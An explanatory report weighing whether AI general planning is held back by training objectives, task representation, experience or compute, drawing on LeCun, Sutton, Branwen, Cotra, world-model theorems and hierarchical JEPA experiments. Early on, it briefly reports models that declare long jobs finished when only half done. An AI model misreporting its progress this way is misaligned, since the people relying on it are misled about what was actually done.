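# Is general planning in AI limited by training methods and task representation, or by compute?

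## What planning is and what could limit learning it

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. A route finder plans when it picks the turns between two addresses, and a chess program plans when it gives up a pawn to make a capture five moves later. General planning is the ability to do this across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. Strong planning is general planning at or above expert human level over weeks or longer.

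Large language models, neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text, now write software and do other jobs that take many steps, but they do so unevenly. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, describes models that solve very hard problems in one go but, over a job of several hours, lose track of an earlier decision or declare the work finished when it is half done. Forecasters disagree about whether closing that gap would take more computing power, better training methods, better ways of presenting the task, or more varied experience.

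### States, actions and a model of consequences

The usual mathematical framework for planning is the Markov decision process, described in *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020). A state is the situation at one moment, such as the position on a chessboard. An action is something the agent, or decision-maker, can do in that state. A transition function gives the probability of each next state after each action. A reward function assigns a number to each step, so a goal can be represented as a reward for reaching it. The agent tries to maximize the total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in every state.

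Planning also needs a model of the consequences of actions. Moerland and colleagues define a model as something a system can query for the result of any action in any state, in any order. For example, a person in a maze without a map must open a door to find out what is behind it and then continue from there, while a person with a map can follow a route in thought, return to the start and try another. A system that learns such a model from data has a world model.

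Planning is hard even with a perfect model of the world. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) classifies the general planning problem, in its standard logical form, as PSPACE-complete, a class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient general method. It adds that many real-world-scale planning problems are too large to compute.

### Searching, and having learned to plan

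A machine can plan in chess in two different ways. An explicit searcher looks ahead through possible moves and successive replies, estimates how good the resulting positions are, and picks the move that leads to the best one. The strongest engines combine such a search with a neural network that supplies the estimates, according to *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). The search works out an answer for the current position and then discards it, whereas a trained network stores one lasting policy in its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

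Some networks now play without any search. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) describes networks that reach up to human master strength in a single forward pass, which is one run of the position through the network. The strongest learned by imitating which moves a search program had spent its time on. The label "master" needs care because one such player was rated 2895 against people in fast online games but 2299 in a tournament of engines. Much of the calculation has moved from playing to training. Compute, the amount of calculation used for an AI system, therefore includes both training and running it.

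A searchless network may plan, or it may only recognise good moves. Miłosz and colleagues cite evidence that networks of this family represent future best moves internally. They also cite a finding that, on some puzzles, the middle layers compute the winning move but the last layer replaces it with a safer one.

In language models there is a further difference, between plans that the model writes down and plans that it does not. A written plan is text, usually a "chain of thought" that the model produces before its answer. Latent planning happens inside the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each word. (The terms can mislead. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), "internal planning" means planning in written text, as opposed to a separate search procedure.)

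*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives a strict test for latent planning. The network must represent a later word, and that representation must both cause the network to produce the word and shape the words before it. For example, a model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "accountant" has to write "an" first. When Hanna and Ameisen switched off the internal features for the planned word, the models became less likely to choose "an" correctly. A model that completes "The capital of Texas is" with "Austin" may well represent Austin early on, but this is no evidence of planning, because the model would have written "is" anyway.

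Models can plan many more steps ahead when they write the steps out than when they don't. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) gave models a map of several equally long branches and asked for the first step towards a marked endpoint. Large models trained only on final answers learned to plan at most five steps ahead without writing them out. Models that learned to write out the path backwards from the endpoint solved problems of twenty steps, the longest in the test.

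### A worked example

Suppose an agent has three choices at each of ten steps, and only one sequence of choices reaches the goal. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences, and without further guidance the agent may have to check them all. An eleventh step triples the number, to 177,147. With thirty steps, there are about 206 trillion.

If the agent knows a state that it must pass through after step five, it can first search for a way to that state, among 3⁵ = 243 sequences, and then for a way from there to the goal, among another 243. It then has at most 243 + 243 = 486 sequences to search instead of 243 × 243 = 59,049, which is about 121 times less work.

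More computation and a better representation are thus two ways to solve the same problem. Task representation means how states, actions, goals and past steps are presented to the model, and here the improvement is a single mark on the map. The table shows the longest plan that the agent is sure to find with a given amount of computation.

| Sequences it can check | Steps, no subgoal | Steps, known halfway subgoal |
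|---|---|---|
| 486 | 5 | 10 |
| 59,049 | 10 | 18 |
| 177,147 | 11 | 20 |

The agent must either be given the subgoal or find it. An agent that has only a list of candidate halfway points, and spends up to 486 checks on each, loses its advantage after 121 candidates. Real problems also differ from this one because different sequences often lead to the same state and rules of thumb rule out many of them early. *Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs* (2020) gives an example on a small grid using A\*, a search method that tries the most promising squares first. A\* visited 28 squares with no subgoal and 13 with the best single one. That saves about half the work, far less than a factor of 121, but the grid is small and A\* already had an estimate of distance to guide it.

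### How a network learns to plan

Training changes a network's weights to improve a quantity called the training objective. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage for a language model, the objective is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The network assigns a probability to each possible next token, and training raises the probability of the one that came next, so the network gets feedback at every token. Pretraining encourages planning only indirectly, to the extent that working out where a proof or recipe is heading makes its text easier to predict.

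In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a reward scores the result, and training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, describes how these attempts have grown longer. Around 2022, each attempt was a single reply of about 500 tokens, scored by a second model trained on human preferences. Later attempts were chains of mathematical reasoning that could exceed 30,000 tokens, and only the final answer was checked. Agents that browse the web or write software now act over 10 to 100 turns or more.

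In such long attempts, it is hard to work out which earlier actions caused a later success or failure. This problem is called credit assignment, and it gets harder as the horizon grows. The horizon is the number of steps between a decision and the result that shows whether it was good. (One forecasting model uses "effective horizon length" to mean something different, how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the AI system helped.) Several common methods give every token in an attempt the same credit. If an agent makes one wrong tool call at turn 3 and then acts correctly dozens of times, as in Zhang's example, these methods count the failure equally against everything it did.

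A better method is to return to the exact situation before turn 3, take a different action, let the rest run under the same conditions, and compare the average rewards. Zhang shows that this comparison measures the action's effect without bias, provided the situation can be restored. A log of the text alone may not be enough to tell even whether the action helped or hurt. Many real environments cannot be restored to an earlier state, so the trainer cannot make this comparison. The alternative is horizon reduction, which is any change that leaves fewer steps between a decision and its feedback. Examples include adding a reward at the halfway point and using larger actions, such as "run the tests" instead of single keystrokes.

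General planning requires transfer, the use of a skill on tasks that differ from those a model trained on. Transfer can fail even between closely related tasks. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a chess network further on puzzles alone, it made the largest puzzle gains in their study but lost roughly 260 points on the Elo scale of playing strength. After a loss of that size, the network would be expected to score about 18% of the available points in games against its earlier version.

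### What "bottleneck" means

The bottleneck is the input whose increase would now raise planning ability most. Economists measure this with elasticity, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines as the percentage change in an output when one input grows by 1% and the others stay fixed. If 1% more compute raised a planning score by 0.3%, and 1% more training experience raised it by 0.1%, compute would be the bottleneck.

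Comparing these limits requires a common unit. Compute can be counted in operations, but a "1% better training objective" has no clear meaning. One solution is to measure improvements in methods by how much compute they save. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) do this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* using the compute-equivalent gain. If a new method needs only a tenth of the compute to match the old one's result, its gain is 10.

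Compute and better methods can each make the other more useful. In the table above, the halfway subgoal lets an agent that can check 486 sequences plan five steps further, and an agent that can check 59,049 plan eight steps further. Tripling the larger budget adds one step without the subgoal and two with it.

Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one. They extrapolated that it would be about 77 times as efficient at the compute budgets of 2017. Several other improvements, including a better optimizer (the procedure that updates the weights), each gave roughly the same gain at every size they tested. Their networks were tiny by current standards, with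 at most 29 million parameters, and were scored on next-word prediction. The result shows that methods and compute can reinforce each other, but the experiments did not test whether they do so for planning.

The bottleneck can therefore change. A laboratory with an outdated method may gain most from replacing it, and further compute may then become more valuable. Cunningham and colleagues make this point about AI progress in general, where the scarce input might be human labour, data, or compute for experiments, training or running models. How much a shortage of one input limits progress depends on how well the others can substitute for it. If planning improves while compute and methods are both advancing, the improvement alone is not evidence that one mattered more than the other. Experiments that vary one while holding the other fixed give much better evidence.

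### Long tasks, long context and lasting memory

Chen and colleagues separate three properties that are often called "long". The first is the number of decisions or actions a task takes to complete, which they call the task's horizon. The horizon equals the delay between the first decision and its feedback only if all feedback comes at the end.

Context length is the number of tokens a model can attend to at once. Anthropic lists a context length of one million tokens for its Claude Fable 5.2 model, and everything counts towards it, including instructions, tool results and the model's own output. Zhang cites a set-up in which agents repairing software averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. A run of that length would fit into Claude Fable 5.2's context seven times over, so if the model lost track of the task, it would not have run out of context.

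Long-term memory is the whole system's ability to keep information from one session available in a later one. For example, Anthropic's memory tool lets a model keep files outside its context window and read them in later conversations.

A system can handle long tasks, use a long context or remember past sessions without being able to do the other two. It can complete a long task with a short context if it keeps summarising what has happened, though it may drop something it needs later. A model with a very long context can start each session with no memory of earlier ones, and a system that remembers a user's preferences may only ever be given single-step tasks.

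Much of this depends on the harness, the software that passes observations to a model, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. Chen and colleagues report that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness, so a longer time horizon does not by itself prove that the network has become better at planning.

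Some forecasters argue that planning is too vague and general a skill for any fixed training method to teach, so progress depends on better training objectives and task representations. Others expect general methods to produce it given enough compute. A third group holds that the limit is a shortage of varied experience with usable feedback. The three groups disagree about whether larger models plan better without changes to how they are trained, how much a new objective or representation adds at equal compute, and how far planning transfers to unfamiliar tasks.

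## The view that no fixed training method can teach general planning

No single writer appears to make the whole argument that planning depends on better objectives and representations, so the version below combines claims from several writers.

1. The word "planning" covers many different computations, so training has no single skill to find.
2. Training finds the cheapest way to satisfy its objective. When feedback comes quickly, that is usually something simpler than planning far ahead.
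3. With more compute and the same objective, training therefore finds more of these cheaper solutions.
4. Strong planning has to wait for new objectives and new representations.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and later founded the company AMI Labs, comes closest to stating the conclusion. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that AI needs a few conceptual breakthroughs and scaling up current methods will not be enough.

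LeCun also doubts that one method can solve every planning problem. His example is the General Problem Solver, a 1950s program whose inventors thought a machine could solve any problem by searching, as long as it could check whether a proposed solution was good. But most interesting problems have too many possible solutions to search. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 10 cities has 181,440 routes to compare, and with 20 cities he has about 61 quadrillion. LeCun concludes that every intelligent system, including a person, has to specialise. His argument therefore can't show that machines will plan worse than people, and he has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain.

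### Why long-range planning might come late

Peter McCluskey (2023), in *When Will AIs Develop Long-Term Planning?*, expected AI to be able to do 90% of the average worker's tasks within a decade, but thought that long-term planning might lag behind. One of his reasons is that few animals seem to plan more than a few days ahead. Beavers build dams and squirrels store food, but these are probably specialised instincts that they can't apply to new problems. General planning is clearly useful to humans, so if evolution took so long to produce it, it is probably hard to produce. Language is a counterexample, because it also appeared late, yet machines have learned it from text.

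McCluskey also points to children, who take years to learn to plan even though they would benefit from planning at birth. According to a summary he got from ChatGPT, children between three and six begin to understand "tomorrow" but struggle with "next week", and only later do they save money or study for a future test. He infers that AI systems might need longer training, or more varied contact with the world, than he expected to be practical within ten years. A shortage of experience would explain this evidence at least as well as a poor training method would.

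His main reason is that planning needs a general understanding of cause and effect, while AI training at the time consisted almost entirely of finding correlations in large datasets. Correlations can mislead a planner. Suppose that half of a company's projects are in trouble, and that managers call a crisis meeting for 90% of these and for 10% of the healthy ones. The meetings raise a troubled project's chance of success from 20% to 40% and have no effect on healthy projects, which succeed 90% of the time. A model trained only on records of meetings and outcomes will find that projects with a crisis meeting succeed 45% of the time and projects without one 83% of the time. These predictions are accurate, but anyone who planned by them would cancel the meetings. More records of the same kind would make the two percentages more exact but would not reveal that the meetings help.

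This is a good case for the claim that more compute under the same objective won't help, but the problem arises only because the records omit which projects were in trouble. Text often includes such explanations, and it also describes experiments in which someone changed one thing and observed the result. A model that acts for itself, as in reinforcement learning, can learn directly what its actions do. For this reason, McCluskey expected robots to learn better causal models than language models do.

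McCluskey found few good examples of AI planning in 2023. OpenAI had trained a network to make a diamond pickaxe in the game Minecraft, which takes an expert player about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. But the network seems to have received a reward for each of the 11 other items it had to collect on the way, so at any stage of training it only had to work out how to get the next item. This is horizon reduction, and the people who chose the rewards had already done much of the planning.

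The premise about simple solutions comes from a comment under McCluskey's post. The commenter argues that training mostly uses short-term feedback, because hardly anyone has time to wait years for results, and that something simpler than long-term planning is usually enough to get good feedback. For example, a programming agent rewarded when the tests pass can either patch the faulty line or reorganise the program to make next year's changes easy. Both earn the same reward, and the patch is easier to learn. But the commenter called long-term planning "hard but maybe not super hard", which is a much weaker claim than that no training method can teach it.

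Another writer, in an online essay drafted in January 2023, claimed that even people have no general planning ability. On this view, human long-range planning is a set of separate habits that people pick up from each other. Someone who applies to university is usually doing what people around them do at that age, rather than working backwards from a life goal. Cultures keep the habits that happen to work, so the behaviour looks like planning. The evidence for this is mostly introspection. If the view is right, it supports the premise that planning is many different things, but it also gives some hope to people who want to scale up existing methods, because imitating an enormous amount of human text is a reasonable way to learn habits that people pass on largely in words.

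### Is planning too vague to teach?

Vagueness alone does not prevent a training method from working, because language use is vague too. It includes telling jokes, translating contracts and explaining a diagnosis, and no definition covers all of it, but models learned to do these things by predicting the next word. LeCun admits that this surprised him. He had worked on predicting video for at least ten years, hoping that a system would learn from it how the world works, and found that the same idea worked far better for text.

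LeCun argues that a model can give every word a probability because the number of words is finite, but that nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) quotes him as saying that understanding language "turns out to be easy", unlike understanding the real world.

So the important difference between language and planning may be the feedback. Books supply a great many sentences, each an example of correct language. A history of a bridge records what the builders did, but it seldom records the plans they rejected, and it can't record how those plans would have turned out. The argument would be stronger if its first premise were that planning lacks plentiful feedback that rewards only good planning. This problem is more specific than vagueness, and better experience might solve it without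 a new objective.

Planning can also be defined precisely. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel et al., 2025) defines an agent that is good at reaching goals in general. The paper assumes an environment with a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent can see the whole state and get from any state to any other. A simple goal is to be in a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. The agent can also receive a sequence of such goals, or a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot may have to either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

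An agent counts as competent up to depth n if its chance of reaching each goal of depth n or less is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent must have learned a world model. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can use them to estimate P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. For any n above 1, the error of the estimate is at most

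√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for an agent that can handle 11 subgoals, 0.07 for one that can handle 101 and 0.02 for one that can handle 1,001. Even an agent that fails often must have an accurate model if it can handle long enough sequences. Its model can still be inaccurate about rare events, though, because a small absolute error can be many times larger than a tiny probability.

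The proof gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose that pressing a button sometimes turns on a light. The agent will press it 100 times, and must commit in advance to either "the light comes on at most 60 times" or "the light comes on more than 60 times". A competent agent picks the more likely goal. If someone repeats the choice with different thresholds, the threshold at which the agent switches goals shows roughly how often the button works.

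Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the definition of competence. Their choices still revealed a fairly accurate model of the environment, and the average error was smaller for agents that could handle deeper goals, shrinking at about the rate the theorem predicts. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments that the agent can't fully see, and to less general agents that only have to handle goals combining two different subgoals.

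The theorem weakens the premise that planning is many unrelated computations, because planning for all these goals depends on the same knowledge of what actions do. An agent with an accurate model could in principle use it to plan for any goal, though the search for a plan may be too large in practice. The theorem also proves only that the agent has a model, not that it uses the model to plan.

The result from Richens and colleagues leaves open how to train an agent capable of general planning. They argue that it favours systems with an explicit world model, since learning one is unavoidable. But the result applies equally to networks not designed to have one. They also suggest that training on a varied set of simple tasks could be enough to produce a world model, as many people who want to scale up existing methods expect.

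A second theorem in the same paper is more favourable to the sceptics. It shows that an agent's choices can be perfect for single-step goals and still reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. Training that rewards only immediate results therefore does not require a world model. The theorem does not settle whether next-word prediction requires one, because that training can reward a model for working out where a text is heading.

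### LeCun's alternative

LeCun proposes to change both what a model learns to predict and how it represents the world. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes his plan, whose basic component is a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. To train one on video, a programmer has one network, the encoder, represent each of two successive clips as a list of numbers. Another network, the predictor, learns to predict the second list from the first. The predictor doesn't have to predict the picture itself, so the encoder can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the positions of the leaves on trees beside a road.

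The model could make perfect predictions without learning anything if the encoder gave every clip the same representation. Training therefore also pushes the representations to contain as much information about the clips as possible.

Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, call the full design the hierarchical JEPA. It stacks several of these models, and each level predicts further ahead in less detail than the one below. In LeCun's example, the top level represents a cook making crêpes. It can predict that the cook will fetch flour, milk and eggs, mix them and fry the batter. A lower level represents pouring a ladle of batter, and the lowest represents the cook's hand movements, which are predictable only a moment ahead.

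To plan, the top level searches for a sequence of abstract actions that leads to a state close to the goal. The states predicted along the way become subgoals for the next level, which searches for more detailed actions that reach them. This continues down to movements a robot can carry out. The robot makes the first movement, observes the result and plans again.

LeCun thus disagrees with a literal version of the claim that no fixed training method can teach planning. His own proposal is a fixed training method, in which a system learns mostly by watching and less often by acting, and it would refute the claim if it produced general planning. He objects to language models in particular. Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, "les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine"* (2026) reports a lecture in Paris that September in which he said that they are not a viable path to human-like intelligence.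 He thinks that a planner should search among abstract states, whereas a language model on its own produces one word after another without searching.

### What systems of this kind have achieved

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a model trained on a large collection of videos and then on less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings. To choose a movement, the system tried many random sequences of actions in its world model, kept the ones that ended closest to a picture of the goal, and repeated the process with variations on those. It controlled arms in two laboratories absent from its training data and moved the gripper to within 4 cm of its target.

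Picking up an object and putting it somewhere else was harder, and people had to help with the plan. They gave the system three pictures, showing the gripper holding the object, the object near its destination, and the final goal. The system worked towards each in turn, for a fixed number of steps.

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) replaced this help with a second level of planning, which predicts further ahead and generates the intermediate states. Given only a picture of the final goal, the single-level planner failed in all 50 attempts to move a cup and all 50 to move a box. The two-level planner succeeded in 70% of the cup attempts and 60% of the box attempts. The single-level planner fails because it always tries to get closer to the goal position, while the task requires the arm to move away from it for a while.

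The second level matters more as the goal gets further away. The table shows success rates in two simulated tasks, pushing a T-shaped block into position and finding a way through mazes that the system did not see in training.

| Task | Distance to goal | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block | 25 steps | 84% | 89% |
| Pushing a block | 50 steps | 55% | 78% |
| Pushing a block | 75 steps | 17% | 61% |
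| Maze | 5–8 squares | 100% | 100% |
| Maze | 9–12 squares | 84% | 95% |
| Maze | 13–16 squares | 44% | 83% |

On the block task, single-level planners with as many parameters as the two-level planner still did not match it, and some got worse. However, a conventional robot model that takes instructions in words and outputs actions directly, without searching through a world model, moved the cup in 68% of attempts, nearly as often as the two-level planner. It succeeded in only 36% of attempts with the box, and it had learned from about 77 times as much data.

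In those experiments, both levels represented the world in the same way. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) gave each level its own representation, as LeCun, a co-author, had proposed. When a simulated four-legged robot had to walk through a maze, a system with one level succeeded 18% of the time. A system with three levels succeeded 73% of the time and used less computation for planning. The higher levels kept the robot's position but mostly dropped the position of its legs.

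Part of the gain came from the representation. With the single-level planner, measuring distance to the goal in one of the higher-level representations gave success rates between 21% and 31%, depending on the model and the representation. Searching in stages accounts for most of the rest. More levels do not always help. A fourth level lowered success in the maze to 63%, and even a third did badly on the block-pushing task, probably because the recordings were too short to provide enough training examples for that level.

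The same paper contains a good example of a model learning a shortcut. When Zhang and colleagues trained their model on videos of real robots in many different rooms, it learned to represent the room and ignore the robot, because the room stays the same and is easy to predict. Its plans were useless as a result. The researchers fixed this by adding a term to the objective that required the model to infer the action taken between two successive states. This supports the sceptics on two points, because the original objective had an easier solution than the one the researchers wanted, and a better objective removed it. However, the researchers have only scored the plans against recordings of human operators, and have not yet tried them on a physical robot.

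All of these systems do short physical tasks, mostly in the kind of environment they trained on. They show that representation can matter a great deal for planning, but they are far from planning across many kinds of task. None of the experiments compares them with a large language model. LeCun accepts that language models are good at coding and mathematics, which he regards as predictable domains. Writing a long program also means choosing many steps towards a goal, so in accepting this he limits his claim largely to the physical world.

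### Impossible, unaffordable or slower

The claim that existing training methods can't teach general planning could mean that they would fail with any amount of compute, that they would need more compute than anyone could afford, or only that better methods would succeed sooner.

There is little support for the idea that fixed training methods would fail no matter how much compute they used. The crisis meetings are the closest example, since no amount of computation can recover a cause that the data leave out. That limit applies to one kind of data, and not to a model that can also act. Hanna and Ameisen found latent planning in language models only over short stretches of text, but their finding shows that training based on next-word prediction can produce some planning.

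McCluskey's forecast is closer to the claim that training would need an impractical amount of compute or experience. In a search with three choices at each step, the number of paths triples with each step, so a million times as much compute extends the search by only about twelve steps. If training on an unchanged objective left models searching in this way, no realistic amount of compute would make them strong planners. Richens and colleagues give another reason to expect training to be demanding, which is that training a general agent must be at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world. But a model that discovers useful subgoals during training would avoid the exponential growth in search, and nobody has shown that ordinary training can't produce such a model.

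The experiments with hierarchical planners give the most direct support to the claim that existing methods are merely slower. The two-level planner matched or beat the single-level one with as little as a third of the planning compute. Someone who believes in scaling could reply that at most three times as many chips would make up the difference. That reply works only if the saving stays about the same on longer tasks. In the block-pushing task, the two-level planner's lead grew from 5 percentage points at 25 steps to 44 at 75, which suggests that the saving may not stay the same. To find out, researchers would have to measure how much extra compute the single-level planner needs to reach the same success rate at each distance.

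## The view that general methods and more compute are enough

People who expect compute to be enough can accept that a well-designed planner beats a worse one on the same chips, but they think such leads do not last. Sutton, a reinforcement learning researcher, argues this from 70 years of AI history in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He writes that researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first, but then progress stalls and a simpler method that can use much more computation overtakes theirs. Computation has become exponentially cheaper, so a method that can use more of it keeps improving.

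Chess is the best-known case. The machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. Sutton describes similar histories in speech recognition and computer vision. He concludes that search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit, and that researchers should give machines ways to make discoveries instead of building the discoveries in.

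Sutton's argument counts against some improvements to planning but not others. It counts against having a person mark a halfway point on a map, because that builds in a human discovery. A two-level robot planner that generates its own intermediate states is much closer to what he recommends, even though people had to invent a new way to train it. So his argument does not defend next-word prediction or any other particular training objective. His examples also come from fields with quick, clear feedback, such as chess, where a game has a result within hours and can be replayed a million times, unlike a ten-year business plan.

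### How scale could replace shortcuts with skills

The sceptics argue that training finds shortcuts because they are the simplest way to satisfy the objective. Gwern Branwen (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, agrees, but argues that the simplest solution changes as models and datasets grow. A network can probably memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would take up, so training on a small dataset does not favour the procedure. With enough data, the general procedure becomes the simpler solution, because no network can memorise all the arithmetic on the internet.

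Branwen wrote this after OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model 117 times the size of its predecessor. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although it had been trained only to predict the next word. The "strong scaling hypothesis" generalises from this result. It holds that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can train ever larger networks on varied data, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all that data. Planning should be one of these behaviours.

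However, next-word prediction rewards the rarer skills very weakly. Suppose a model guesses at random between "he" and "she" in a sentence about someone called Janelle. The guess adds one bit to the model's error. Branwen's example sentence has 73 characters, so this is about 0.014 bits per character, while the model's total error is still between one and two bits per character. Drifting into an irrelevant argument in an essay adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. A model therefore learns these skills last, and Branwen expects them to be the most valuable.

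Branwen also lists ways the idea could have failed. The world might not contain enough text, or a network might use all its capacity on more facts and never learn to reason. GPT-3 made these worries less pressing, but Branwen knew of nobody who had predicted its abilities in numbers or could say what a larger model would learn. The hypothesis therefore includes no estimate of the model size at which planning should appear.

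The evidence about planning itself was thin. Branwen credits MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, with learning to search implicitly. But MuZero's designers gave it a search procedure, and it learned the model of the game that the search used. Branwen also cites CoinRun, a simple video game. Agents trained on hundreds of levels got worse at other levels, while agents trained on thousands began to cope with new ones. That result supports the view that varied experience is the limit at least as much as it supports the case for compute.

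### A trillion times more compute

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), a philosopher who forecasts AI, imagines that computers became a trillion times faster in 2016 and asks what researchers could have built by the end of 2020. (An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten.) In this scenario, a training run that actually used 10²³ operations could have used 10³⁵.

One of his five projects enlarges AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, to the size of a human brain and trains it on about 30,000 different games, in the hope that it will learn skills that work across many of them. Another makes copies of a 10¹⁷-parameter language model work together. One copy splits a task into parts, others do the parts, and another combines the results. A program then creates 50,000 such organisations, keeps the ones that perform best, and repeats this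 for 50,000 generations. The remaining projects are simulated evolution, automated engineering design and brain simulation.

Kokotajlo thinks there is a 90% chance that this world would have produced transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Such an AI would presumably have to plan well, though he does not test this separately. He says AlphaStar relied more on rules of thumb than on long-term planning, because opponents could sometimes trick it into repeating a stupid move.

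In a blind search with three choices at each step, a trillion times more compute adds only 25 steps. Kokotajlo's projects instead use compute mainly for learning and for trying out a huge number of designs. This supports the claim that compute can substitute for insight, because a large enough search through designs may find a good way to organise a planner even if no researcher can think of one. It gives less support to the claim that scaling up a single training method would produce a system that can plan.

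In the comments, Rohin Shah objected to the brain simulation project. The same procedure for a roundworm, which has 302 neurons, would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations and cost about $3, yet he had not heard of anyone succeeding at it. He expected the project to fail because researchers would not know how to specify details such as how the neurons connect and how the brain receives its inputs. Kokotajlo replied that a worm may be harder to simulate per neuron than a human, and admitted that he had not studied the research. The objection applies to only one project, but it is a good example of a problem limited by something other than the cost of compute.

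### What a long horizon costs

Kokotajlo chose 10³⁵ operations because it was roughly the median in an earlier forecast. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020, using the human brain and evolution as guides. Her main formula turns long-range planning into a price:

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

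F is the number of operations the model performs per second of activity at human speed. H is the effective horizon length, which is how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped. H is long if rewards are rare, luck affects the results, or actions take a long time to have their effect. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of stretches of experience, each H seconds long, that the model needs.

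Cotra's example is a model that can master an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumes 10¹¹ operations per second, 3 billion parameters, K = 1,700, α = 0.8 and a horizon of one hour, or 3,600 seconds. The result is

10¹¹ × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations.

(Her printed calculation has 10¹¹ where the parameter count should be, but her answer fits 3 billion parameters.) At 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, this would cost about $230 million. With a horizon of one second and all else equal, it would cost about $65,000.

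The table applies the same formula to a model the size she expected for transformative AI, with 10¹⁶ operations per second and 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train.

| Effective horizon | Multiplier | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1 | 6 × 10³⁰ |
| 1 hour | 3,600 | 2 × 10³⁴ |
| 1 day | 86,400 | 6 × 10³⁵ |
| 1 year | 32 million | 2 × 10³⁸ |

On this view, existing methods can learn to make long plans, but the training may take an extremely large amount of compute. Cotra considered every horizon from one second to several years plausible, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. She took long horizons seriously because people can learn new skills from little experience, and natural selection may have needed whole generations to separate better learners from worse ones. Training a model to have the same ability might require comparably long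 tests.

The formula assumes that existing methods would work, so it can't be used to show that they would. According to the research group Epoch AI, Cotra left a 10% chance that all her estimates were far too low. Kokotajlo disagrees with her about how likely 10³⁵ operations are to be enough. He calculates that someone who puts that chance at 80% instead of 50% should expect transformative AI about ten years sooner.

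### Testing the multiplier

A later experiment tested whether a longer horizon really works like a multiplier. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, trained networks of many sizes on three simple video games, on a one-against-one version of the battle game Dota 2, and on labelling handwritten digits. Game scores can rise unevenly with compute, so the researchers measured each agent by the least compute that any model in the same family needed to reach its score. They call this intrinsic performance, I, and found that it approximately follows

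I^(−β) = (N₀/N)^a + (E₀/E)^b,

where N is the number of parameters, E is the number of interactions with the environment, and the other symbols are positive constants for each task. The two terms on the right represent a shortage of model size and a shortage of experience. If the second is much larger than the first, a bigger model hardly helps. For most tasks, the best model for a given compute budget was smaller than in language or image modelling, sometimes by several orders of magnitude, so more of the budget had to go on experience.

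Hilton and colleagues varied the horizon only in the digit task. The agent got a reward for each correct label, and its answers didn't affect which digits came next, so a training method could have credited each reward to the latest answer alone. The researchers instead made it credit earlier answers too, over horizons of 1 to 256 steps, which added noise. A longer horizon mostly changed the relation between compute and the best model size by a constant factor and left the exponent unchanged. H is also a constant factor in Cotra's formula.

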